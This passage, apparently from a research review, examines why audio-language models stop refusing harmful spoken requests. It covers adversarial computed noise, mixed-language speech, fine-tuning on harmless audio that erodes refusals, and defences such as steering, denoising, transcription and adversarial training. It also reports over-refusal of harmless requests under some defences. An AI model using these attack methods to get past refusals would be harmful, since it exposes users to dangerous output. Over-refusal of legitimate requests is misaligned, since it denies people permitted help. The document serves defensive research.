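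These findings suggest a more direct test of altered speech. Researchers could measure how strongly the model leans towards refusal, and how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, on original and altered versions of the same recordings. If the lean towards refusal fell but the separation remained, the alteration would have weakened refusal without stopping the model from detecting harm. If both disappeared while the model could still repeat the words, it would have processed the words but failed to classify the request as harmful.

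### Models that stop refusing after harmless training

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when the audio is unaltered. Roh and colleagues tested their three fine-tuned models with ordinary synthetic speech. Because the encoder was frozen, it produced the same vectors as before fine-tuning, so any increase in harmful answers had to come from how the backbone responded to them.

They wanted to know whether harmless recordings do more damage when they resemble harmful requests, and which kind of resemblance matters. They measured the distance between two recordings by the angle between their vectors, a and b:

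distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The researchers measured the distance between harmless recordings and harmful requests in three ways. For semantic distance, they compared the meaning of the transcripts. For acoustic distance, they used WavLM, a speech model whose vectors emphasise the speaker's voice, intonation and recording conditions. For a mixture of the two, they used Whisper's encoder, which captures both words and sound. They then trained each model on the harmless recordings closest to harmful requests by one of these measures, or on a random selection of harmless recordings.

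The table gives the highest harmful-response rate each method produced across three sizes of training set, on the same 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Random selection | Similar meaning | Similar sound | Similar in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 32.69% | 87.12% | 34.62% | 33.08% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 24.62% | 32.12% | 3.65% | 24.42% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 12.31% | 12.50% | 23.46% | 37.69% |

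Recordings close in meaning to the harmful requests weakened Kimi-Audio's safety the most, while Qwen2.5-Omni was more sensitive to recordings that sounded like the requests. The similar-sounding recordings made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model prepares sound for its backbone. Kimi-Audio uses two encoders, one of which keeps mostly the content of speech. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses Whisper's output and may discard details of the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni passes Whisper's output on with little change, so more of the sound reaches the backbone.

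This explanation is plausible, but the results don't fit it consistently. The researchers describe the mixed measure as the most damaging for Audio Flamingo 3, but the model's highest rate came from selecting by similarity of meaning, and the mixed measure was no more damaging than random selection. Kimi-Audio's rate after training on random recordings was 5.38%, 2.88% or 32.69%, depending on the size of the training set, so modest differences between methods may mean little. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate stayed below 2% after training on two other collections of harmless speech.

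The largest result also depended on the test. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, the rate for the version of Kimi-Audio that reached 87.12% rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%.

Acoustic distance may partly measure whether a voice is synthetic. All the harmful requests came from one speech synthesiser, and some harmless synthetic recordings on unrelated subjects were at almost zero distance from them in Whisper's representation. The closest harmless questions included one about when scientists developed the polio vaccine.

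### Does the model still recognise harm?

Roh and colleagues didn't test directly whether their fine-tuned models still recognised harm, but inferred it from several results.

The models' general ability changed little, so they had not simply lost the ability to follow speech. On a spoken reasoning test, Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 52.5% to 48.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose slightly. The Kimi-Audio version tested here gave harmful answers to 65.58% of the requests, so it wasn't the version that reached 87.12%.

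The internal signal associated with refusal weakened sharply at the same time. The researchers estimated it by comparing requests that the original model had refused with those it had answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, its strength near the end of the backbone fell from about 186 to between 8 and 34 in the versions that gave the most harmful answers. Training on transcripts of the same questions left the signal much stronger and lowered the harmful-response rate to as little as 2.12%, so for this model the damage depended on the questions being spoken.

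The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker. The original model refused 519 of the 520 requests, so the researchers had only one answered request to compare them with when estimating its refusal signal. Text training also did more damage than audio training in most conditions, the reverse of the pattern in Audio Flamingo 3.

A short written instruction to refuse harmful requests restored refusals almost completely. Kimi-Audio's harmful-response rate fell from 65.58% to zero, Audio Flamingo 3's from 24.42% to zero and Qwen2.5-Omni's from about 30% to 0.58%. If the models could no longer recognise harm, a general instruction shouldn't have helped them tell which requests to refuse.

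But an instruction can also make a model refuse indiscriminately. Ceccatelli and colleagues found that a different safety instruction raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmless requests from about 11% to 89.3%. The restored refusals would show that the fine-tuned models still recognised harm only if those models refused harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A classifier trained on the models' internal vectors, like the ones Liao and colleagues used on other audio-language models, would provide more direct evidence.

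Because the encoder was frozen, it produced the same vectors for the same audio before and after fine-tuning, yet the fine-tuned models answered requests they had previously refused. Refusal can therefore fail without unfamiliar audio. This doesn't show what happens when someone alters a recording and leaves the model unchanged, because fine-tuning can weaken refusal throughout the backbone, while an alteration can act only through the vectors it produces for one request.

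### Noise in the training recordings

Roh and colleagues also ran a small experiment to separate the size of a shift in sound from its direction. They added café or traffic noise to the harmless recordings that had damaged Kimi-Audio most, then repeated the fine-tuning. They added no noise to the harmful test requests.

| Training recordings | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.62% |
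| Clean | 87.12% |
| With café noise | 0.96% |
| With traffic noise | 18.46% |

Café noise and traffic noise moved the recordings by similar distances in the representation, 0.12 and 0.14, but had opposite effects on safety, so the size of the shift alone does not explain those effects. The model trained with café noise was safer than the original, while the one trained with traffic noise was four times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer.

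The researchers suggest that café noise, which contains many voices, made the training recordings less like the harmful requests, which use a single synthetic voice, while traffic noise left a single speaker. Training on the café recordings would then have had less effect on the model's responses to those requests. They call the analysis exploratory, and it covers one model and two kinds of noise. On the second set of harmful requests, the two results were much closer, at 11.18% and 14.70%.

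These figures describe what a model learns from noisy recordings, not how it responds to a noisy request, so they don't show whether noise makes a spoken request safer or more dangerous. They are still a reason to distrust any single measure of unfamiliarity, because two alterations can move recordings equally far from the originals but affect refusal very differently.

### Comprehension and refusal in the same test

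Ceccatelli and colleagues come closest to measuring both factors together at test time. They synthesized 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts as clean speech in five European languages, then in mixtures of two languages. A judge sorted each reply to a harmful request into a refusal, a harmful answer, or a deflection, which neither refused nor addressed the request. The table gives the averages for all nine models.

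| Reply | One language | Two languages, neither English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request answered | 70.9% | 55.7% |
| Harmless request deflected | 4.6% | 16.7% |
| Harmful request refused | 81.54% | 69.76% |
| Harmful request deflected | 2.00% | 9.28% |
| Harmful request answered | 16.39% | 20.92% |

Mixing languages impaired comprehension, since models answered fewer harmless requests and deflected more of them. Yet harmful answers became more common in eight of the nine models, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 6.80% to 16.83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 2.72% to 7.92%. Worse comprehension alone should have made harmful answers rarer, as it did answers to harmless requests.

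Excluding deflections gives a rough estimate of how the models treated requests they understood. Of the replies that either refused or answered harmfully, 16.7% were harmful in one language and 23.1% in the mixtures. The estimate is rough because a model can also refuse a request it hasn't understood, and the judge counted empty replies as refusals.

SALMONN was the exception, with its harmful answers falling from 24.80% to 10.67%. It scored only 3.8% on a separate transcription test, while most of the other models scored above 85%. Poor comprehension may explain why it seemed to become safer, although its replies shifted mainly towards refusals rather than deflections. Some of those refusals may have been empty replies.

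Differences between models also show that understanding doesn't guarantee refusal. Voxtral answered 68.5% of the harmless mixed-language requests and gave harmful answers to 49.83% of the matched harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Voxtral on every comprehension test and gave far fewer harmful answers.

The rise in harmful answers is less certain than the fall in refusals. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 76.7% of replies to the mixed-language requests, and most disagreements were over whether a reply was a deflection or a harmful answer, so the judge may have counted some vague replies as harmful. It almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer, but poor comprehension alone can reduce refusals.

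These failures may also have little to do with sound. Ceccatelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing languages weakened the refusals of text models. They had Audio Flamingo 3 transcribe each request before answering, and its rate of harmful answers still rose, from 23.60% to 27.83%. The study shows that comprehension and refusal can weaken to different degrees in the same models. It supports the idea that there is a gap in safety training across languages, but doesn't establish a similar gap for altered voices.

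### What is missing for altered sound

Aloufi and colleagues use a scoring method that would suit altered speech. They first check whether a reply shows that the model understood the request, then calculate refusal and harm rates only for the requests it understood. This measures the formula's r and q without the influence of I.

On clean speech, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal refused 50.0% of the harmful requests it understood and gave harmful answers to 9.9%. Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% and gave harmful answers to 11.4%. For both models, about one in five of the replies that didn't refuse was harmful (q ≈ 0.2), so counting every failure to refuse as a harmful answer would have overstated the rate of harmful answers about fivefold.

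The researchers also added faint computed noise to Qwen2-Audio's recordings. The model still understood most of them, and its answers stayed close in meaning to those it gave to clean speech. The comparison of clean and noisy recordings covers the answers' speed, length, meaning and tone but not the refusal rate, so it doesn't show whether the model became less likely to refuse requests it understood.

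Other work gives a rough idea of how I changes with louder noise. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added white noise to harmless audio tasks and found that Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5 kept their accuracy until the noise was as strong as the original sound (0 dB), after which accuracy dropped sharply. If spoken requests behave similarly, a rise in harmful answers while the noise is quieter than the speech would probably reflect weaker refusal, and a fall once the noise is louder would probably reflect lost words. The tasks included recognising animals and emotions, which may need different information from understanding a request.

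Testers may not notice when a model has misheard. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), models had to recover information from background speech while someone else spoke in the foreground. As the background speech went from 8 dB louder than the foreground to 8 dB quieter, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 62.5% to 15.6%. The share of its misses that it flagged also fell, from 44.4% to 6.2%. Its unflagged misses therefore rose from about 21% of all cases to about 79%. GPT Realtime 2.1 flagged roughly half of its misses at every level.

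If a model mishears a harmful request and confidently answers a different, harmless question, a judge who checks only for harm will rate the reply as safe.

Asking the model what it heard would expose many of these cases, but a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the information in its original reply. *VoxSafeBench* asked models about sounds that should have changed their answers, such as a child's voice. Leading models usually identified the sound when asked, and they responded appropriately when the same fact was written out, but they often failed to do so when it was conveyed only by the audio. They may have recognized the sound and failed to act on it, or they may have missed it until the question drew their attention to it.

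The model's reply can provide better evidence. A refusal that correctly names what the speaker asked for, or a harmful answer on the right subject, shows that the model understood the request. A bare "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether it did. Counting each kind of reply for original and altered versions of the same recordings, with harmless requests as a control, would show whether an alteration mainly affects hearing or refusal.

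## Does training for unfamiliar audio remove the weakness?

Training audio-language models on altered harmful speech makes them refuse more of it, but the main study tested only the kind of alteration used in training. Defences that add no altered audio have reduced harmful answers by as much or more, sometimes in tests that changed the wording of requests rather than their sound. Developers can therefore strengthen refusals without exposing a model to new sounds, so it is hard to tell whether unfamiliar sound was the problem.

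### What an intervention can show

Comparing existing models can't settle the question, because they differ in too many ways. An intervention changes only one thing. If a gap in the training data causes the failures, filling that gap should reduce them.

A good experiment would train three copies of one model. The first would be trained on harmless altered speech, to test the acoustic version of the explanation. The second would be trained to refuse requests in altered speech, to test the refusal-coverage version. The third would be trained to refuse the same requests in ordinary speech, to show how much of any gain came from more safety training.

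The researchers should also keep some alterations out of training. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests with added noise and 20% of requests with raised pitch, and training it to refuse harmful requests with added noise lowers the rate for noise to 2%. If the rate for raised pitch stays at 20%, the model has learned to handle noise, but raised pitch is as unfamiliar as before. That would fit a narrow form of the refusal-coverage version, but the training would not be a general fix. If the rate for raised pitch also falls to 2%, the model may have learned to refuse harmful requests across a wider range of sound, or it may refuse more of everything. The researchers could distinguish these by checking whether the model also refuses more harmless requests with the same alterations.

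A cure also doesn't prove a cause. A model that refused every request would give no harmful answers, whatever had gone wrong before.

### Putting altered speech into safety training

Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, built two small audio-language models and trained them to refuse altered harmful requests. Training alternated between four hours of synthetic harmful speech and 150 hours of harmless spoken questions. In one pass, the researchers added noise computed to defeat the current model to the harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. In the next, they trained it to answer the harmless questions. For comparison, they gave other copies ordinary safety training on the same harmful requests without the noise.

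They then computed new noise against each finished model, using 66 harmful requests kept out of training. The table shows the larger model's share of safe answers.

| Training | No noise | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1% | 41.5% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training | 97.0% | 81.2% | 48.5% |
| Safety training with noise | 100% | 93.9% | 71.2% |

Under the strongest attack, the model responded safely to about 15 more of the 66 requests after training with noise than after ordinary safety training. The real failure rates are probably higher for both, because the automatic judge flagged only 65% of the answers that people labelled unsafe. If it failed to flag the same share of unsafe answers after both kinds of training and never flagged a safe one, about 79% of the answers were unsafe after ordinary training and 44% after training with noise.

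The result supports the idea that refusals fail on inputs that safety training didn't cover, but it gives little support to the acoustic version of that idea. The noise that made the models fail was barely audible. The signal-to-noise ratio was above 50 dB, higher than in most everyday speech, which means the speech had more than 100,000 times the power of the noise.

The amount of harmless speech mattered as much as the altered requests. With the same four hours of harmful speech, the larger model's share of safe answers under attack was 18.2% when it trained on 25,000 harmless questions, 60.6% with 50,000, and 71.2% with 160,000. Training on noisy requests with the fewest harmless questions protected the model less than ordinary safety training with all 160,000. The smaller model did best with 50,000 harmless questions, but only 33.3% of its answers were safe.

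Alexos and colleagues varied the strength of the noise but not the type of alteration. They didn't test the models on changes in speed or pitch, or on street noise, so the models may have learned to resist only one kind of computed noise. They measured whether answers were relevant, but not how often the models refused harmless requests.

### Rebellion

Huang and colleagues' *Rebellion* alters the model's representations during training rather than the recordings. They conjecture that the failures are caused by drift away from the original request's representation. If so, a model that learns to refuse despite the worst possible drift should also resist the attacks.

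They started from ordinary training on worked reasoning. Qwen2-Audio learned from 1,000 harmful questions, with reasoning that led to a safe answer, and 2,000 harmless ones, all in plain synthetic speech. The training minimises

α × L_safety(w) + (1 − α) × L_harmless(w)

where w stands for the model's weights, each L measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and α sets the balance between safety and ordinary tasks. *Rebellion* adds a shift ε to the representations of the safety examples:

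min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ: α × L_safety(w, ε) + (1 − α) × L_harmless(w)

The inner step looks for the shift, of length at most ρ, that does the most damage to the model's safe answers. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answer despite the shift. Finding the worst shift exactly would take too long, so the method approximates it from the gradient g, the direction in which the safety loss rises fastest:

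ε = ρ × g / ‖g‖

If g were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and with ρ = 10 the shift would be (6, 8). Each training step calculates and applies the shift, measures the safety loss again and updates the weights.

The table compares the results. The computed noise is a sound added after the request, and the researchers made it afresh for each model.

| Test | Original Qwen2-Audio | Ordinary reasoning training | Rebellion |
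|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: plain requests | 12.31% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers: reworded requests | 68.55% | 50.56% | 0% |
| Harmful answers: computed noise | 90.00% | 26.25% | 1.25% |
| Harmful answers: noise four times as long | not given | 90% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers: maths | 5.4% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Correct answers: biology | 28.00% | 43.55% | 46.13% |

The percentages for noise are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests 80 test requests. If so, *Rebellion* lowered the number of harmful answers from 21 to 1 under the shorter noise and from 72 to 26 under the longest.

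The method didn't stop the noise from changing how answers began. Under the longest noise, 65% of the model's answers still began with "Sure", as the attack was designed to make them do, but only 32.5% of all answers were harmful, so at least half of those that began with "Sure" ended harmlessly. In the paper's example, the model agrees to help, then returns to reasoning about safety and refuses. The noise apparently still moved the representations far enough to change the first word, but the model recovered afterwards.

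*Rebellion* favours the representation version over the acoustic one, because the model became more resistant to noise without hearing any in training. It doesn't clearly favour the representation version over the refusal-coverage version, because each shifted representation was paired with a safe answer, which also extended safety training to the vectors around each harmful request.

The result on reworded requests is a reason for caution about both. *Rebellion* completely removed the failure on these requests, even though rewording doesn't change the acoustic conditions. The training may have given refusals a wider margin for error, which would help against any disturbance, familiar or not. A useful control would apply shifts of the same size in random directions, or shift the harmless examples instead of the harmful ones.

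The two weaknesses may have different causes. In another run, the researchers trained on the safety examples alone, without shifts. This greater emphasis on refusal cut the harmful-response rate on reworded requests to 0.56% but barely helped against computed noise, where the rate was 87.5%. As in the experiments by Alexos and colleagues, models seem to resist noise better when their training also includes plenty of harmless speech.

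The limit on the size of the shift also has to be chosen carefully. When it was ten times as large, the harmful-response rate under noise rose back to 28.75% and accuracy on biology fell to 38.71%. The study tested only one model, from 2024, and did not test ordinary changes of speed, pitch or background sound. It also doesn't show how often the model would wrongly refuse harmless requests, since maths and biology questions are too unlike harmful ones to provoke many refusals.

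Evidence from text suggests that stabilising a model's activations may not be the best way to keep it refusing harmful requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two methods, one that trains a model to give the same output with and without an irrelevant cue, and one that trains it to keep the same activations. Matching outputs defended more strongly against jailbreaks, while matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

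### Strengthening refusal without new audio

Some defences push the backbone towards refusing without changing the model's weights or the recording. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model 100 harmful spoken requests, once as they are and once with a typed refusal, "I cannot assist with that", added to the input. The average difference between the two sets of activations at each layer is that layer's refusal direction, v.

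Adding v to every input would also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers remove the part of v that overlaps with ordinary harmless speech. They find the ten directions in which the activations for 100 harmless requests vary most, collect them in a matrix U, and keep only the remainder:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

For example, if v is (3, 4) and harmless requests vary only in the first number, v⊥ is (0, 4). The method adds a small multiple of v⊥ to the model's activations at every layer while it answers.

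On the older Qwen2-Audio, *SARSteer* lowered the harmful-response rate on clean speech from 51.6% to 10.8%, a cut of 79%. It lowered the rate from 27.2% to 7.2% (a 74% cut) on requests with random noise added, and from 24.4% to 6.0% (75%) on requests with computed noise. The defence was about as effective on clean speech as on altered speech, which suggests that it strengthens refusal in general. Noise made harmful answers rarer even without the defence, probably because it hid some of the words.

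The direction had to come from typed text, because using the difference between harmless and harmful speech raised Qwen2-Audio's harmful-response rate from 51.6% to 84.0%.

The effect is much smaller on newer models. The table compares *SARSteer* with AdaShield, a written safety instruction that the researchers adapted from image models. The harmless requests are worded much like the harmful ones.

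| Model and defence | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SARSteer | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdaShield | 25.2% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni, none | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, SARSteer | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, AdaShield | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| Voxtral Mini, none | 34.0% | 0.4% |
| Voxtral Mini, SARSteer | 30.0% | 0.8% |
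| Voxtral Mini, AdaShield | 2.4% | 54.0% |

*SARSteer* adds few refusals of harmless requests here, but it added many in a later test. Liao and colleagues retrained it on their own data for Qwen2-Audio and played the model harmless requests that sound harmful. The model refused 36.8% of these without *SARSteer*, which raised the rate by 41.6 percentage points. The two teams used different harmless requests, and the newer models in the table refused few of them to begin with, so neither figure shows how much *SARSteer* increases such refusals in general.

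Liao and colleagues' own defence, *AEGIS*, uses a small classifier that reads a middle layer of the backbone and scores how likely the request is to be harmful. Added components in the later layers push the answer towards refusal only if the score is high enough. The researchers tested six models on three collections of attacks. *AEGIS* lowered the average unsafe rate from 17.9% to 0.4% when its training included examples from the collection under test, and to 2.6% when it did not.

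This is a proper test on unseen attacks, and most of the benefit remained. But matching training examples still made a difference. On one collection, the unsafe rate of Gemma 4 E4B, the newest model, fell from 16.9% to 0.2% with them and only to 7.5% without them. The collections differ mainly in wording, language and the number of speakers, and *AEGIS* used the part of AJailBench labelled "Origin", which seems to contain the unaltered prompts. The test therefore doesn't show whether a defence that works against one change of sound also works against another. *AEGIS* raised refusals of harmless requests by 6.3 points on average when its training included the collection under test.

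A written instruction can make models much less likely to give harmful answers to altered speech. When Feng and colleagues added a defensive prompt to ten open models, the rate of harmful answers fell from 22.3% to 2.2% for changes such as pitch and noise. It fell from 37.6% to 9.7% for harmful requests wrapped in a story, where the sound was ordinary. The models must already have been able to refuse most of the altered requests, since the prompt did not teach them anything about sound. But some of those refusals were probably indiscriminate, because the share of harmless requests that the models refused rose from 17.1% to 46.1%. Those harmless requests were unaltered, so the refusal rate for altered ones could be even higher.

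### Cleaning or transcribing the recording first

A developer can make a recording more ordinary before the model processes it, instead of training the model to handle a wider range of audio. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2-Audio with noise computed to defeat the model's refusals. Without a defence, 20.5% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.2% after a standard denoising program cleaned the recordings.

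Denoising made the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows its word error rate on two sets of audiobook recordings and a quality score from 1 to 10 for its answers to general questions about audio.

| Defence | Errors, clean speech | Errors, harder speech | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoising | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Added white noise, weakest | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
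| Added white noise, strongest | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| Patching 5% of backbone activations | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

Denoising the attacked recordings and adding random noise to them both made the answers safer. Denoising brings a recording closer to normal speech, so its success seems to support the acoustic version, but added noise moves the recording further away. Random noise on its own led to no harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni. These results fit an attack that depends on a precise pattern, which either cleaning or extra noise can disrupt. At the strongest setting, some of the added safety may also have come from lost words.

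A direct test of the representation version would move the vectors of an altered recording back towards those of the original. The experiment in the last row of the table comes close to this. Djanibekov and colleagues identified the activations that the computed noise changed most and replaced them with those from a clean copy of the same request, which made up to 99% of the answers safe. The change in activations is therefore a large part of why those attacks work.

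The researchers also tried setting the sensitive activations in the backbone to zero, and this worked nearly as well as restoring their normal values, so the altered activations didn't necessarily cause harm by being unfamiliar. Their safety score can also count a meaningless reply as safe. One intervention in the audio encoder protected the model well but raised its word error rate on clean speech to 85.93%, so the model could hardly have understood the requests. For patching, the safety tests used the true clean recording, which a real defender wouldn't have, while the tests of ordinary tasks used a denoised copy.

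Transcribing the speech first removes the sound altogether. Liao and colleagues put Whisper large-v3 in front of Qwen2-Audio and measured the unsafe rate on their three collections:

| Collection | Direct audio | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|
| AJailBench | 12.55% | 12.15% |
| JALMBench, selected attacks | 16.70% | 31.09% |
| Conversations between several speakers | 42.45% | 3.17% |

Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.4 points. Transcription nearly eliminated unsafe answers to the conversations, had almost no effect on AJailBench, and made the selected JALMBench attacks more successful. Many of these prompts contain tricks of wording, which a transcript preserves. Qwen2-Audio may also have misinterpreted the audio of some JALMBench prompts but interpreted Whisper's transcripts of them correctly. A fairer test of the hypothesis would be to transcribe plain requests in which only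 the sound had been altered.

A guard that takes the spoken request as input can also miss altered speech. Feng and colleagues tried VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper, whose encoder was trained on a very wide range of audio. For requests altered by signal processing, it lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 22.3% to 18.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%. The encoder's broad training evidently didn't make the guard reliable.

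Another defence, ALMGuard, tries to trigger refusals by adding sound. It builds on work, described by Luo and colleagues, in which models relied on particular mel-frequency bands to judge safety and on different features to understand speech. If so, an alteration could disrupt those bands and weaken refusals while leaving the words clear. But when Liao and colleagues tested ALMGuard on Qwen2-Audio, the unsafe rate rose slightly or moderately on all three collections. In their frequency audit, Chen and colleagues also found no single band that accounted for the effect of their noise.

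### Does broader training cure mishearing?

Training on more varied audio is a standard remedy in speech recognition. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, name noise augmentation and training under many recording conditions as the traditional methods. The *Index-ASR Technical Report*, for example, describes a benefit from noisy training data. But varied data isn't sufficient. Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, still struggles with noise and accents despite the family's broad training data, so model size also matters.

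In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on some distortions helps audio-language models with others. They froze each model and trained only a soft prompt, eight vectors placed between the audio and the question. The training recordings included white noise, silenced segments and misleading voices. The target was the model's own answer to the clean recording, except for completely silent recordings and noise with 100 times the power of the original sound, where it was "CANNOT DETERMINE".

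The researchers measured how often a model gave the same answer to the clean and distorted versions of a question. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the soft prompt raised this consistency from 80.9% to 84.3% under moderate noise, which was included in training. Under reverberation, which was not, consistency rose from 78.3% to 79.6%. The accuracy lost to reverberation shrank from 6.4 points to 5.5 on average, but it grew in four of the nine pairings of model and benchmark. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to an unseen distortion, but the gain in consistency was less than half the gain under noise.

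*AnchorPrompt* also made the models better at declining when they should. Audio Flamingo 3 had answered every question about silent recordings, but with the method it answered at most 6.7% on any benchmark. Under the most severe noise, the three models still answered 3.3% to 13.4% of questions, and most of those answers could only be guesses. They wrongly declined at most 0.3% of questions about clean recordings, compared with up to 33.4% with a written instruction to decline when unsure. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by at most 1.2 points and often rose.

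These are refusals for lack of evidence, and Mousavi and colleagues didn't test harmful requests. The acoustic version predicts that the soft prompt would also make responses to altered harmful requests safer, while the refusal-coverage version predicts little change. Running the existing soft prompts on harmful recordings would be an easy way to test this.

Training on more harmless audio could even make a model less safe. In an additional run, Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on harmless recordings from the MMSU collection, chosen for their similarity to harmful requests. Its harmful-response rate rose from 4.62% to 71.15%. On a second set of harmful requests, the same training raised the rate only from 14.16% to 15.34%. In their runs with added noise, the effect also depended on the kind of noise. A developer who trains a model on varied harmless audio would therefore need to retest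 its refusals.
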